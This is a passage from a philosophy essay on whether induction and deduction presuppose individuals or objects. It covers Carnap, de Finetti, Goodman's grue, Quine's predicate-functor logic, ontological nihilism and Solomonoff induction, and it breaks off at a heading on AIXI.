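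In inductive logic, the individuals have to be distinct, because if "a" and "b" named the same thing, "b is F" would follow from "a is F" by deduction. Carnap also held that inductive logic should treat all individuals on a par, so that swapping a and b never changes a probability. He thought earlier authors had assumed this without saying so, since they stated their theorems in terms of how many things have a property, never which things. Together, these points may suggest that learning from experience requires distinct individuals whose identities don't matter.

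But treating individuals on a par is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning. Equal weights on the states also treat individuals on a par, yet they don't produce learning. Now suppose someone gives the four rows of the table the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. She thinks b is more likely to be F than a is (0.6 against 0.5), so she doesn't treat them on a par. But because her prior connects the two facts, finding that a is F still raises her probability that b is F from 0.6 to 0.8.

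She could even leave out the individuals. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) points out that Carnap's finite languages are equivalent to languages whose basic symbols stand for whole sentences. She can write p for "a is F" and q for "b is F", keep her four weights, and get the same 0.8. An inference of this kind doesn't logically presuppose any individuals other than the symbols themselves. Individuals become important when somebody asks why p should bear on q. An answer could begin with the fact that a and b are both ravens, but the letters p and q don't include that information.

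General laws face a difficulty when there are infinitely many individuals. With N individuals and one property there are N + 1 structures, so the hypothesis that every individual is F has an initial probability of 1/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Carnap found that in a language with infinitely many individuals, every purely general sentence has an initial probability of 0 or 1. A law that starts at 0 fails Keynes's condition and stays at 0. Carnap's reasoner can still make predictions. After observing ten individuals that are all F, it assigns probability 11/12 to the next one being F, and 11/111, or about 0.1, to the next hundred all being F.

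### Exchangeability

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that rules like Laplace's use exchangeable priors, which give every reordering of a set of observations the same probability. In Carnap's terms, permuting the names in a sentence leaves its probability unchanged. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) describes this principle as so well accepted that it can be assumed throughout.

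De Finetti's theorem is that if a sequence of observations could go on for ever and stay exchangeable, the reasoner's probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes that each observation comes out F with the same fixed chance θ, independently of the others. She doesn't know θ, so she spreads her belief over its possible values. Her probability for any particular sequence with s Fs in n observations is the average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s), weighted by how strongly she believes in each θ.

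If she spreads her belief evenly from 0 to 1, she gets the weights in the last column of the table, and her predictions follow Laplace's rule. If she is certain that θ is 1/2, she gives all states equal weight and learns nothing. That is a fault in a general theory of induction, but it is right for someone who knows that she is tossing a fair coin. The condition that the sequence could go on for ever also matters. Suppose she draws two balls, without replacement, from a bag that contains one red and one black ball. The draws are exchangeable, because either order is equally probable, but if the first ball is red, she is certain that the second isn't.

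De Finetti's reasoner doesn't have to assume that a coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, which seems to be a lasting property of a lasting thing. She judges only that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and the theorem entitles her to talk as if there were a fixed chance. But she does have to regard her data as instances of the same sort of event. In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, an imaginary follower of de Finetti begins by picturing infinite collections of instances of one measurement, so someone has already decided what counts as an instance.

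Carnap thought that a measure was hardly acceptable unless it treated individuals alike. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti saw exchangeability as one assumption a reasoner might make about a subject, not as a demand of rationality. He also studied partial exchangeability, in which observations fall into types and order is irrelevant only within each type. A birdwatcher might treat the ravens within each of two valleys as interchangeable, and let what she sees in one valley count for somewhat less in the other. De Finetti regarded this as a form of reasoning by analogy, which she can do only if she has first sorted the ravens by valley.

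### Positions in place of things

An inductive reasoner doesn't need names for things. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap described coordinate languages, whose individuals are positions. Speakers of such a language use numbers instead of names, and say that position 3 is blue rather than that a certain thing is blue. The pixel description of the rolling ball works this way, with one number for the frame and one for the pixel's place in the row.

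It is easy to tell whether two positions are the same. Position 3 differs from position 5 because 3 and 5 are different numbers, and we never have to work out whether a position seen today is one that went out of sight yesterday. A ball is then a series of positions with similar qualities, much as it was for Russell.

Positions also have an order, which a reasoner ignores by treating them all alike. Suppose a pixel alternates between dark and light for ten frames, ending with a light one. Five of the ten frames have been light, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/12 that the next frame is light. Most people would expect a dark frame. If the reasoner instead counts changes between neighbouring frames, all nine transitions have been changes, and the same rule gives a probability of 10/11 that frame 11 differs from frame 10. The two calculations use the same data and rule but count different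 instances. A reasoner who treats whole frames as exchangeable also can't learn that pixel 9 lights up four frames after pixel 5, because that pattern depends on the order of the frames.

On Carnap's view, it is hard to see how evidence could settle whether to reason about things or positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that for him a measure of confirmation belongs to a linguistic framework, and that accepting a framework includes accepting its rules for testing statements. No observation counts for or against anything until somebody has adopted a framework, so the choice between things and positions would be a practical decision.

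A reasoner who isn't committed to Carnap's frameworks can instead give some prior probability to the hypothesis that frames are interchangeable and some to the hypothesis that each frame depends on the one before, then update both probabilities on the ten frames. She still needs individuals of some sort to state the hypotheses, but the frames themselves can serve as those individuals.

### One raven or ten

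Ravens, unlike positions, can go out of sight and come back. Suppose a birdwatcher who assumes that ravens keep their colour has seen a black raven on each of ten mornings, and wants to know the probability that the next new raven she sees will be black. If she has seen ten different ravens, Laplace's rule gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11/12. If the same raven came every morning, she has seen only one instance, and the rule gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3.

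She can leave open which story is true and begin by giving each a probability of 1/2. If there were ten ravens, the probability that all ten are black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which comes to 1/11. If there was one raven, the probability that all ten sightings are black is 1/2, because if the first is black, the rest must be too. The sightings therefore raise the probability of a single raven from 1/2 to 11/13. Her prediction that a new raven will be black is 11/13 × 2/3 + 2/13 × 11/12, which is 55/78, or about 0.705. If she had assumed that each sighting was a different bird, her prediction would have been 11/12, or about 0.917.

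So a reasoner can infer identity from data, in this case from colours alone. But the inference relies on her assumption that a raven keeps its colour. If ravens changed colour at random overnight, ten black sightings would be equally probable under both hypotheses, and she could learn nothing from them about how many birds there were.

She also needs a language in which she can state both stories. Carnap specified that different names refer to different individuals, as *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* mentions. If her ten names are names of ravens, the one-raven story is a contradiction and has a prior of zero. She can instead let the names refer to sightings and add the relation "is a sighting of the same raven as", but Carnap's theory offered little help with relations. He noted that existing theories of probability had restricted at least their important theorems to properties,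 and that logicians couldn't yet say how many structures a finite language with relations has. There are 115,975 ways to group ten sightings by raven, and the birdwatcher considered only two. Programmers have since built systems that use data of this kind to infer how many objects there are.

An observer who only wants to predict the next sighting can reason about sightings alone. Suppose that, on the one-raven story, the same bird will come again tomorrow. Her probability that tomorrow's sighting is black is then 11/13 × 1 + 2/13 × 11/12, or 77/78. She can get the same figure without mentioning ravens, by giving a prior probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that all sightings have the same colour. In de Finetti's terms, she puts a quarter of her belief on θ = 0, a quarter on θ = 1 and spreads the rest evenly in between. This prior also meets Keynes's first condition, because it gives "every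 sighting is black" a probability above zero from the start.

But she asked about a raven she hadn't seen before. She can't ask that in a language that describes only colours and mornings, because a list of colours doesn't distinguish new birds from ones she has already seen. Her question presupposes identity in the logical sense, although her method of answering it does not.

### Grue

All these calculations assume a set of predicates, and their results depend on which set is chosen. If we add a second predicate, G, to Carnap's language but don't observe whether anything is G, his formula gives a probability of 3/5, instead of 2/3, that b is F once a has turned out to be F. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in a 1953 lecture, *The New Riddle of Induction*, that the choice of predicates can cause much worse problems than this.

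Goodman thought that philosophers should stop trying to justify induction from outside inductive practice. He held that we justify induction the same way we justify deduction. We show that an inference follows the rules and that the rules fit the inferences we accept, correcting each in light of the other. The remaining problem was to say which hypotheses an instance supports. In his sense, an instance confirms a hypothesis only if it gives the hypothesis some credibility that carries over to other instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do. But finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are third sons, even though the men are clearly distinct objects.

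Goodman introduced the word "grue" to show how serious the difficulty is. A thing is grue if someone has examined it before a time t and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Suppose we have examined ten emeralds before t and all were green, and therefore also grue. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that an emerald we first examine after t will be green, and also 11/12 that it will be grue, which for that emerald means blue. These probabilities can't both be right, since they add up to more than 1. So we can't apply the rule to both green and grue, and nothing in its form determines which to prefer.

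The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this doesn't show that the word is defective, because somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t and otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman argued that we should prefer "green" because people have used it in successful predictions much more often, which makes it, in his term, better entrenched.

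The riddle arises whether or not we assume lasting bodies, so it doesn't show that induction needs objects. Believing in lasting bodies doesn't help with emeralds, because all emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour. Those examined before t would stay green, and the others would always have been blue. In a coordinate language, which has no bodies, we can define a predicate that applies to green positions up to number 100 and to blue positions after that, and the same problem arises at position 101. Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence is also affected, because it refers to very similar events, and someone who thinks in terms of grue will count a green event before t and a blue one after it as similar.

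### Quine's kinds

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced Goodman's riddle to the same source as an older puzzle by Carl Hempel. If a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black, then a green leaf should support the law that all non-black things are non-ravens. The two laws are equivalent, so the leaf should also support the claim about ravens. Goodman had dealt with this puzzle separately, arguing that if we set aside everything else we know, a piece of paper that is neither black nor a raven equally confirms that no ravens are black, so it doesn't favor the claim that all ravens are black.

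Quine's answer to both puzzles is that instances support a generalisation when its terms apply to kinds, whose members resemble one another. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens don't. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue. He admitted that kind and similarity are so closely connected that neither explains the other very well. But he thought any learner has to begin with some standard of similarity, because it could never form a habit if every stimulus were equally like every other. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle, for example, will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

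Quine thought that natural selection could explain why this inborn standard works as well as it does. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how a person's sense of similarity changes with age and how scientific theory eventually supplies standards far from the animal ones. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine calls relative similarity objective but denies that natural kinds are. Quine's claim about the inborn standard concerns what learners presuppose psychologically, but he says they begin with a way of comparing stimuli, and a red circle on a card is a stimulus whether or not the animal takes it for a thing.

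But a standard of similarity doesn't provide a way of counting instances. A green leaf is one non-black non-raven, its left half is another and its stalk is a third. Colour doesn't help, since there is no definite number of green things on a tree. Even a respectable kind, such as copper, can leave the number of instances open. Suppose an experimenter who knows nothing else about copper tests one wire and finds that it conducts electricity. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next wire will conduct. She then cuts her wire into ten pieces, tests each one, and finds that they all conduct. If each piece counts as an instance, the rule now gives 11/12, so cutting up the wire has made her considerably more confident.

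Her ten pieces may resemble pieces of other copper wires as much as they resemble one another, so similarity alone won't correct her mistake. She can correct it by considering that they all came from one wire, just as the birdwatcher considered that the same raven might have come every morning. She could also expect bits of metal that lay side by side to behave alike, and so give the second bit less weight than the first. This expectation, like Russell's postulate, is about nearness, and she can hold it without deciding where one wire ends and the next begins.

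## Languages that describe the world without objects, 1957 to 2023

The experimenter who cut up her copper wire didn't know how many instances she had, but she could still talk about pieces of metal. Since the 1950s, philosophers have described languages whose speakers seem not to refer to anything, including pieces of metal, positions and moments. If these speakers can draw every deductive inference that other people can, deduction doesn't logically presuppose individuals.

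### Reporting features

The "it" in "It is raining" doesn't refer to anything, and Spanish speakers leave it out and just say *llueve*. Strawson called such sentences feature-placing, because they report that a feature such as rain or snow is present without mentioning anything that has it. *Ontological Nihilism* (Turner 2009) credits Strawson with noticing that people could in principle report cats in the same way, by saying "It is catting" instead of "There is a cat".

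A birdwatcher who speaks this way can still make some deductions. From "It is ravening or it is crowing" and "It isn't crowing", she can infer "It is ravening". But she can't report that a raven is black, because "It is ravening and it is blacking" is also true when a white raven sits next to a black cat. If she said that it is ravening and blacking at one small place, she would be referring to a place and attributing two features to it. Turner points out that even "It is raining" may covertly describe a place, though he sets this worry aside out of charity.

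The birdwatcher also can't count ravens or recognise one that has come back. Strawson observed that a speaker with only a cat-feature can report more cat, or cat again, but can't distinguish between another cat and the same cat returning, as we do. If it ravens at nine and again at ten, the birdwatcher's reports are the same whether there were two birds or one. If Strawson was right about the hotel guest and his lamp, she can't think of what she observed at nine and at ten as parts of a single world.

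### Quine on "same" and "another"

In the 1957 lecture *Speaking of Objects* and in *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that children start with something much like feature-placing. A small child learns "mama", "red" and "water" in the same way, by learning how much of what goes on around it counts as mama, as red or as water. Adults think of the mother as one body that comes and goes, and of water as stuff scattered about the world. The child's early use of the words shows no sign of this difference.

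To learn "apple" as adults use it, the child must also learn how much counts as one apple and where another begins, which Quine called dividing reference. We can tell that it has learned this when it has mastered plurals and phrases like "that apple", "the same apple" and "another apple". Saying "apple" when there are apples about isn't enough, since the child would do the same if it were only reporting an apple-feature. Quine compared "shoe", "pair of shoes" and "shoe leather", which can all apply to exactly the same material and differ only in what counts as one, or in whether anything does, so pointing at the material won't teach a child which word is which.

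Quine had no more data on infants than Hume did, so his account of what learners presuppose psychologically is only a conjecture. For the logical question, his account identifies which parts of language to try to do without. Variables in logic express much of what "same" and "another" express in ordinary language, and Quine found a way to eliminate variables.

### Logic without variables

Logicians write "Some raven is black" as ∃x(x is a raven and x is black). The existential quantifier, ∃x, means "there is something, x, such that", and repeating x inside the brackets shows that the same thing is both a raven and black. Quine had already removed names by turning them into predicates, so that "Pegasus" becomes "pegasizes", as Decock (2002) describes. In *Variables explained away* (1960) he removed the variables too. The resulting system, predicate-functor logic, has predicates such as "raven"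 and "chases" and six operators, called functors, that make new predicates from old ones. Turner's version has the following functors.

| Functor | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∼ | negates a predicate | ∼Black: isn't black |
| & | joins two predicates, lining them up from the first place | Raven & Black: is a raven and is black |
| Pad | adds an idle place at the front | Pad(Black): holds of x and y if y is black |
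| Minor inversion | swaps the last two places | turns "chases" into "is chased by" |
| Major inversion | moves the last place to the front | turns "x gives y to z" into a predicate of z, x and y, in that order |
| ∆ | fills the last place with "something" | ∆(Chases): chases something |

The table uses variables to explain the functors to readers who are used to them, but the language itself has none. "Some raven is black" goes into it in two steps:

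1. Join the predicates so that x occurs only once. This gives ∃x(x is Raven & Black).
2. Replace "∃x(x is …)" with ∆. This gives ∆(Raven & Black).

∆ fills the one place in Raven & Black to form a complete sentence, ∆(Raven & Black), which we might read as "It is black-ravening". The white raven and the black cat together make ∆(Raven) and ∆(Black) true, but not ∆(Raven & Black). With &, the birdwatcher can join features before she reports them, which she previously could not do.

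Suppose that some raven is black and that all ravens are birds. It follows that some bird is black. Someone using ordinary logic would typically give the black raven a temporary name, reason about it and drop the name at the end. In the functor language, two rules for one-place predicates are enough. The first lets us infer "either ∆(P & Q) or ∆(P & ∼Q)" from ∆(P). The second lets us drop either part of ∆(P & Q), leaving ∆(P) or ∆(Q). The premises are ∆(Raven & Black) and ∼∆(Raven & ∼Bird), which means that there are no ravens that aren't birds.

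1. By the first rule, either ∆(Raven & Black & Bird) or ∆(Raven & Black & ∼Bird).
2. If the second were true, we could drop "Black" and get ∆(Raven & ∼Bird), which contradicts the second premise.
3. So ∆(Raven & Black & Bird) is true, and dropping "Raven" gives ∆(Black & Bird), or "Some bird is black".

No step mentions a particular raven. With the other functors and a predicate for identity, the language can also translate every sentence about relations that logicians can write with "all", "some" and "is the same as". Turner grants that translation preserves entailments between these sentences.

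### Counting chairs

The alternative to functors is to make the features more elaborate. Pruss (2010), in *Reduction and translation*, imagines a community that makes and uses chairs as we do but never speaks of them as things. Where we say there are three chairs here, its members say "It is chairing here with intensity three". If Smith owns all three, they say that it is Smithly chairing here with intensity three.

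This way of talking supports some inferences that we would ordinarily make by counting. If two of three chairs are red and two are broken, we can infer that at least one red chair is broken, because two and two make more than three. The community can reach the same result by a rule that intensities add up. If it chairs with intensity three, and redly with intensity two, then it chairs unredly with intensity one, so at least one of the two units of broken chairing must be red. Likewise, if two of three litres of water are warm and two are salty, at least one litre must be both, although nobody has divided the water into countable things.

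The intensity of chairing is always a whole number, whereas an amount of water can be two and a half litres. We can explain this by saying that each chair counts as one, but the community has to accept it as a fact about chairing. Relations are more of a problem, because the intensity is three whether all three chairs face the wall or two of them face each other, and the community would need a further expression for each such arrangement. Anyone who comes across a stack of chairs also has to work out where one ends and the next begins before reporting the intensity. So speakers must still individuate chairs to use the word correctly, even though none of their sentences refers to a chair.

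The functor language deals with counting differently. To say that there are at least two chairs, we write ∆∆(Chair & Pad(Chair) & ∼Same). "Chair" applies to the first place, Pad(Chair) applies to the second, and ∼Same requires that different things fill the two places. Dasgupta (2009) gives an equivalent formula. To say that there are at least ten chairs, we need forty-five clauses about difference, one for each pair, as in ordinary logic. The language therefore needs the word "same", one of the devices that Quine's child had to master before it could refer to apples.

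Pruss's community can also report some facts about identity over time. Where we would say that two chairs that existed at time t0 exist at t1, they say "It is t0ly chairing with intensity two at t1." Pruss allows that some of our sentences about lasting chairs may have no counterpart in this language. He thinks this could be an advantage if those sentences are the ones that lead to puzzles like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. We could then dismiss the untranslatable sentences as nonsense. This would be harder to accept if they included ordinary sentences such as "This is the chair I lent you."

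### Whether ∆ means "there is"

Ontological nihilists hold that there are no things, although the world has a rich structure that our talk of things captures. In *Towards ontological nihilism* (1995), O'Leary-Hawthorne and Cortens proposed describing that structure in feature-placing sentences. According to Turner, they joined features with adverbs, so that "There is a red cat" becomes "It is catting redly".

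Dasgupta relies on functors instead. His view, which he calls generalism, is that the fundamental facts about the material world involve properties and relations but no individuals. Where we would say that someone loves someone, Dasgupta takes the relation of loving, fills both of its places with his version of ∆, and says that the resulting state of affairs obtains. He avoids the usual quantifiers because we ordinarily take them to range over a domain of individuals. He can accept that Ernest Hemingway is coming to tea, but must deny that such a fact is fundamental. *Quality and Quantifiers* (2018) likewise separates generalism from nihilism, and argues that generalists should also hold that quantifying over objects is a misleading way to represent the world.

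Dasgupta requires every sentence of ordinary logic without names to have an equivalent in his language, and the entailments to match exactly. Turner objects that a match this exact shows that ∆ is just the quantifier under another name. He imagines a man called Eustace who insists that nothing is blue. Eustace calls the sky "eulb", and says that eulb lies between red and green on the spectrum and is the complement of yellow. We would conclude that "eulb" is his word for blue. Turner argues more generally that if two groups share all their words but one, and each uses its odd word in exactly the circumstances where the other would use theirs, then the two words have the same meaning.

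To apply this principle to ∆, Turner separates two uses of ∃x. We use it to keep track of which place in a predicate is which, and to assert that something fills a place. The first use doesn't commit a speaker to the existence of anything. For example, we can form the predicate "is an x such that x is a raven and x is green" without believing in green ravens. Five of the six functors have only uses that carry no such commitment, so ∆ must be used to assert that something fills a place. A nihilist would use ∆ exactly where the rest of us would say "there is something", so by Turner's principle it means "there is something".

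One might object that this argument proves too much, since it seems to turn "It is catting" into a claim about things as well. Turner replies that whether it does depends on how speakers would extend their language to relations. He pictures things as pegs on a board and predicates as rubber bands. Someone who says "It is ravening" throws a band onto a board without pegs. But the band for "chases" has two ends, and ∆(Chases) puts one end down and leaves the other free to be joined to something else. Once it matters whether the ends of two bands land in the same spot, the spots serve as pegs.

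The nihilist could let ∆ use up all of a predicate's places at once, so that ∆(Chases) means that chasing is going on. But then the nihilist can't express "Something chases nothing" by applying ∆ twice with a negation in between, and needs a new primitive operator for it. Because longer sentences can mix "some" and "none" in endless ways, the nihilist will need endlessly many operators and won't be able to explain why sentences formed with one entail sentences formed with another. Turner therefore concludes that the nihilist must accept either a quantifier in disguise or an unlimited vocabulary. *Can we repudiate ontology altogether?* raises a different objection, that nihilists can't make their language intelligible once they have given up objects.

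A nihilist could accept that ∆ and "there is" have the same meaning and conclude that "there is" was never about things. As Pruss notes, a translation can run in both directions, so it doesn't show which side is more basic. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, discusses two geometries of space-time that raise the same difficulty. In one, we speak only of points and use a pair of points in place of a line. In the other, we speak only of lines and use a pair of crossing lines in place of a point. LeBrun adopts a fairly liberal standard of equivalence, on which these are two versions of one theory. He concludes that we can't infer what exists from what a theory quantifies over.

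That may leave open what exists, but Turner is still more convincing about what inference presupposes. On the view that developed from Frege, an object is whatever can fill a place in one thought and recur in others. If a language's speakers arrange places, fill them and state when the same thing fills two of them, the language still gives objects that role, even if it has no symbol for what fills the places. Quine's functors show only that a language can do without a separate stock of names and variables.

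### Stuff

Words such as "water" and "gold" refer to stuff without dividing it into individuals. In *The Metaphysics of Opacity*, Diehl and Mount (2023) propose a formal theory in which the world fundamentally consists of stuff rather than individuals. They arrive at it from a puzzle about identity. George Sand was Amantine Dupin, so by Leibniz's Law whatever is true of one is true of the other. Yet a reader can apparently believe that Sand wrote the novel she is holding without believing that Dupin did. Some logicians respond by giving up Leibniz's Law, but Diehl and Mount argue that this makes little sense if the world is made of individuals.

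They argue that it makes better sense if there is no finest way of sorting things into same and different. In their picture, kinds and portions of stuff form a hierarchy that descends without end, and for any standard by which two portions count as the same, there is a stricter one further down. They also construct mathematical models to show that the theory is consistent, so a world with no individuals at its base can be described without contradiction. But mathematicians ordinarily build such models out of sets with distinct members, so a consistency proof doesn't show that anyone could work with the theory without already having the notion of an individual.

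Diehl and Mount think that understanding quantified sentences requires an implicit grasp of identity, even in a language with no word for it. They cite John Hawthorne's remark that nobody can understand the difference between "Something is F and something is G" and "Something is both F and G" without understanding the difference between one thing and two.

Reasoning about stuff suggests that this is too strong for simple features. Suppose some of the water in the cellar is muddy and all the water is cold. Then some of what is cold is muddy. We can prove this in the same steps as the conclusion about the raven, reading ∆ as "there is some". The first rule becomes the assumption that if there is muddy water, some of it is cold or some of it isn't. This can hold even if water has no smallest parts and no definite number of parts. To tell "Some is muddy and some is cold" from "Some is both muddy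 and cold", we have to grasp whether the mud and the cold overlap, which doesn't require counting.

Reasoning about relations can require individuals again. If some oil is floating on the water and some oil is burning, we may want to know whether the floating oil is the burning oil. Knowing that the two portions overlap won't always be enough. Suppose one patch of oil weighs more than a second, and the second weighs more than a third. To infer that the first weighs more than the third, we need the second patch to be exactly the same portion in both comparisons, because a larger portion that merely overlapped it could outweigh the first. Portions we compare in this way are individuals in the logician's sense, though they needn't hold together or last.

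### The price of doing without

Deductive inference therefore doesn't presuppose bodies or names, and when it concerns only simple features it doesn't presuppose countable items either. To reason about relations, a reasoner needs either an unlimited vocabulary or a way to keep track of what fills which place in a relation. Keeping track of this is most of what logicians mean by having individuals.

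The second option, at its most extreme, uses a separate letter for every fact, such as P for "There is one electron in this region" and Q for "There are two". The letters don't explain why "There are exactly two electrons" entails "There are some electrons", so each entailment becomes a further brute fact. The functor language avoids this with a handful of operators. Rubio argues in *Ideological Innocence* that when two languages can express exactly the same things, neither has a simpler set of primitive concepts in any sense that bears on truth. Logically equivalent theories must be equally probable, so a virtue that only one of them had couldn't be a sign of truth. If he is right, the choice between functors and variables is a matter of convenience.

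Names are convenient because they let us state connected facts separately. If someone knows that a is a raven, that b is a hawk and that b is chasing a, these three facts describe the whole scene. Without names, the facts that there is a raven, that there is a hawk and that something is chasing something leave open which is chasing which. Dasgupta accepts that generalism is holistic because its adherents have to state all the connected facts at once. Turner had made the same objection to nihilism. In *On Doing Without Ontology* (2018), Turner reports being less confident of part of the case against nihilism, and considers a "global" nihilism that describes the whole world at once. In the version published in 2025, simplicity no longer counts against global nihilism, though its holism still may.

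Dasgupta works out what holism would mean for a reasoner who learns things one at a time. If she learns a hundred facts about a group of connected things, one a day, she can record them in a hundred short sentences using names. Without names, she has to replace her entire description every day with one that is a clause longer, writing 5,050 clauses in all. Dasgupta suggests that this is why creatures like us would come to think in terms of individuals even if there were none. She could avoid this rewriting by inserting each new clause into the old description, but she would have to remember that the raven occupies, say, the tenth place, and "the tenth place" would then be her name for the raven.

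## Prediction from bare data: Solomonoff induction and AIXI, 1964 to 2005

Quine's functor language has no names or variables, but its speakers still need predicates such as "raven" and "black". In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed a theory of induction that doesn't need predicates either. A reasoner in this theory receives a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, without being told what they stand for, and has to predict the next symbol.

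The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes a 1956 conversation between Solomonoff and the computer scientist John McCarthy. Solomonoff brought up the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning alone. McCarthy wondered whether we would think a continuation was reasonable if we saw a machine print the beginning and carry on. They got no further. Many machines print the same beginning but continue differently, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

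### Adding up programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the weights on length. In place of machines he used programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in 0s and 1s. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting one particular 20-bit program would be 1 in 2^20. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that a program written this way produces output that begins with x:

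M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Every program that fits the data gets some weight, and the shortest programs get the most. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, but Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that we can correct this.

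We can turn the film of the rolling ball into such a string by writing its frames one after another, twelve symbols to a frame. Suppose that after eight frames only two short programs still fit. One is 200 bits long and lights up pixel 9 in the next frame, and the other is 203 bits long and leaves every pixel dark. The first gets 2^3 = 8 times the weight of the second, so the probability that pixel 9 lights up is about 8/9. If pixel 9 stays dark, the first program drops out of the sum.

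One program might simulate a single ball, and another might simulate the assistant with the duplicate. Both output the same film, so their weights go into the same total, and nobody has to choose between the two programs.

### A limit on total error

Suppose first that a program prints the whole sequence without randomness, and let K be the length of the shortest such program. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sequence's prior probability, which is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each symbol that came up. Each time the predictor favoured a wrong symbol, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which at least halved the product. Since the product can't fall below 2^(−K), the predictor makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser limit, about 1.4 times the length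 of the program, which matches a more general formula that also covers random sequences.

Solomonoff proved his own theorem about random sequences fourteen years after his first paper, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts. It compares M with the true probabilities. For each symbol, we take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the true probability, square it, and average over the ways the sequence might have gone. The theorem is that these errors, added up over the entire infinite sequence, come to at most

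(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 × K,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. In Hutter's statement, the limit holds up to an added constant. The sequence must consist of 0s and 1s (there is a similar theorem for larger alphabets), and a program must be able to compute the true probabilities.

Suppose a camera sometimes misses the ball, and the shortest program for such films has 1,000 bits. The expected total squared error is then at most about 347, ignoring the constant. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average at most about 34,700 predictions can be that far off. That is less than 0.3% of the twelve million pixels in a million frames.

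The theorem doesn't determine when the errors occur. A program that prints 0s until the billionth symbol and then switches to 1s is fairly short, because "a billion" is easy to specify. So the predictor must assign some probability to a change at that point, as someone who took "grue" seriously might. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that for this reason the predictor approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. But such moments are rare. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that after t symbols of a deterministic sequence, the predictor's remaining doubt is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of t.

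The theorem and its proof don't mention objects, so the theorem is a counterexample to the claim that induction can't be justified without presupposing lasting objects. A sceptic like Hume could still ask what justifies assuming that a program can compute the true probabilities. *Embedded Agency* notes that a weaker result holds without this assumption. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by only a limited amount. Some computable predictors track balls, so believing in balls gives a reasoner only a limited advantage in predicting pixels. But when the assumption fails, a reasoner may predict well and still badly estimate hidden quantities, such as what is happening behind the screen.

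The justification also applies to a method nobody can carry out in full. No program can compute K for every string, although Hutter notes that we can approximate it from above by finding ever shorter programs. In the abstract of a 2009 chapter, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

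### What the theory takes for granted

Solomonoff's reasoner starts with symbols that are already separate, the order in which they arrive, a universal machine for measuring program length, and a single stream of data. Any of these might contain a hidden notion of an object.

The symbols are individuals in the logician's sense, like the positions in Carnap's coordinate languages. The reasoner must also recognize when two symbols are both 0s, so it starts with a standard of sameness, as Quine thought any learner must. But it doesn't need to start with the right symbols. Hutter explains that if a program can translate between two codings of the data in both directions, switching codings changes the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most a constant.

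The predictor can also work out what to count as one instance. Suppose an experimenter cuts wires of copper, glass and other materials into ten pieces each, and records a 1 for every piece that conducts and a 0 for every piece that doesn't. With Laplace's rule, she treats each piece as a new instance. A program that specifies each wire's result once and prints it ten times needs one bit per wire, whereas a program that specifies each piece separately needs ten. After a single wire the predictor has no basis for expecting results in groups of ten, but after a number of wires the first kind of program dominates the sum, and it does expect them.

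The reasoner's symbols arrive already in order, whereas Kant thought we can get an order in time only by representing something that lasts. The symbols are ordered in only one dimension. If a picture with 64 pixels to a row arrives row by row, one symbol per pixel, the pixel directly above another is the one 64 symbols earlier. A program that includes the number 64 can use this, so the reasoner can discover the second dimension of space without assuming it.

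Notions of objects could most easily enter through the choice of machine. Suppose machine B has a built-in command for drawing a moving ball and machine A doesn't, but a 1,000-bit program makes A behave like B. Then any program for B can run on A with 1,000 extra bits. For a sequence without randomness, this adds at most 1,000 to the limit on A's mistakes. But before any data arrive, the weights the two machines give to films of balls can differ by a factor of up to 2^1,000, and on a short film the choice of machine may determine the prediction. Solomonoff discussed in 1964 how far his results depended on the machine, and in 2009 he listed subjectivity among the features of his theory. A designer may give the reasoner a preference for objects, or for grue, but the theorem also holds for machines without such a preference.

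Of these assumptions, the single stream comes closest to presupposing a lasting object. The theory treats the first symbol and the billionth as data for the same reasoner, who never has to work out whose data they are. If the symbols come from two cameras, somebody has already merged the recordings into one sequence. Solomonoff's theory thus assumes that somebody has put Hume's heap of perceptions in order and kept other people's perceptions out of it. It doesn't require the reasoner to believe in a lasting self, because no hypothesis has to mention the reasoner.

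### AIXI

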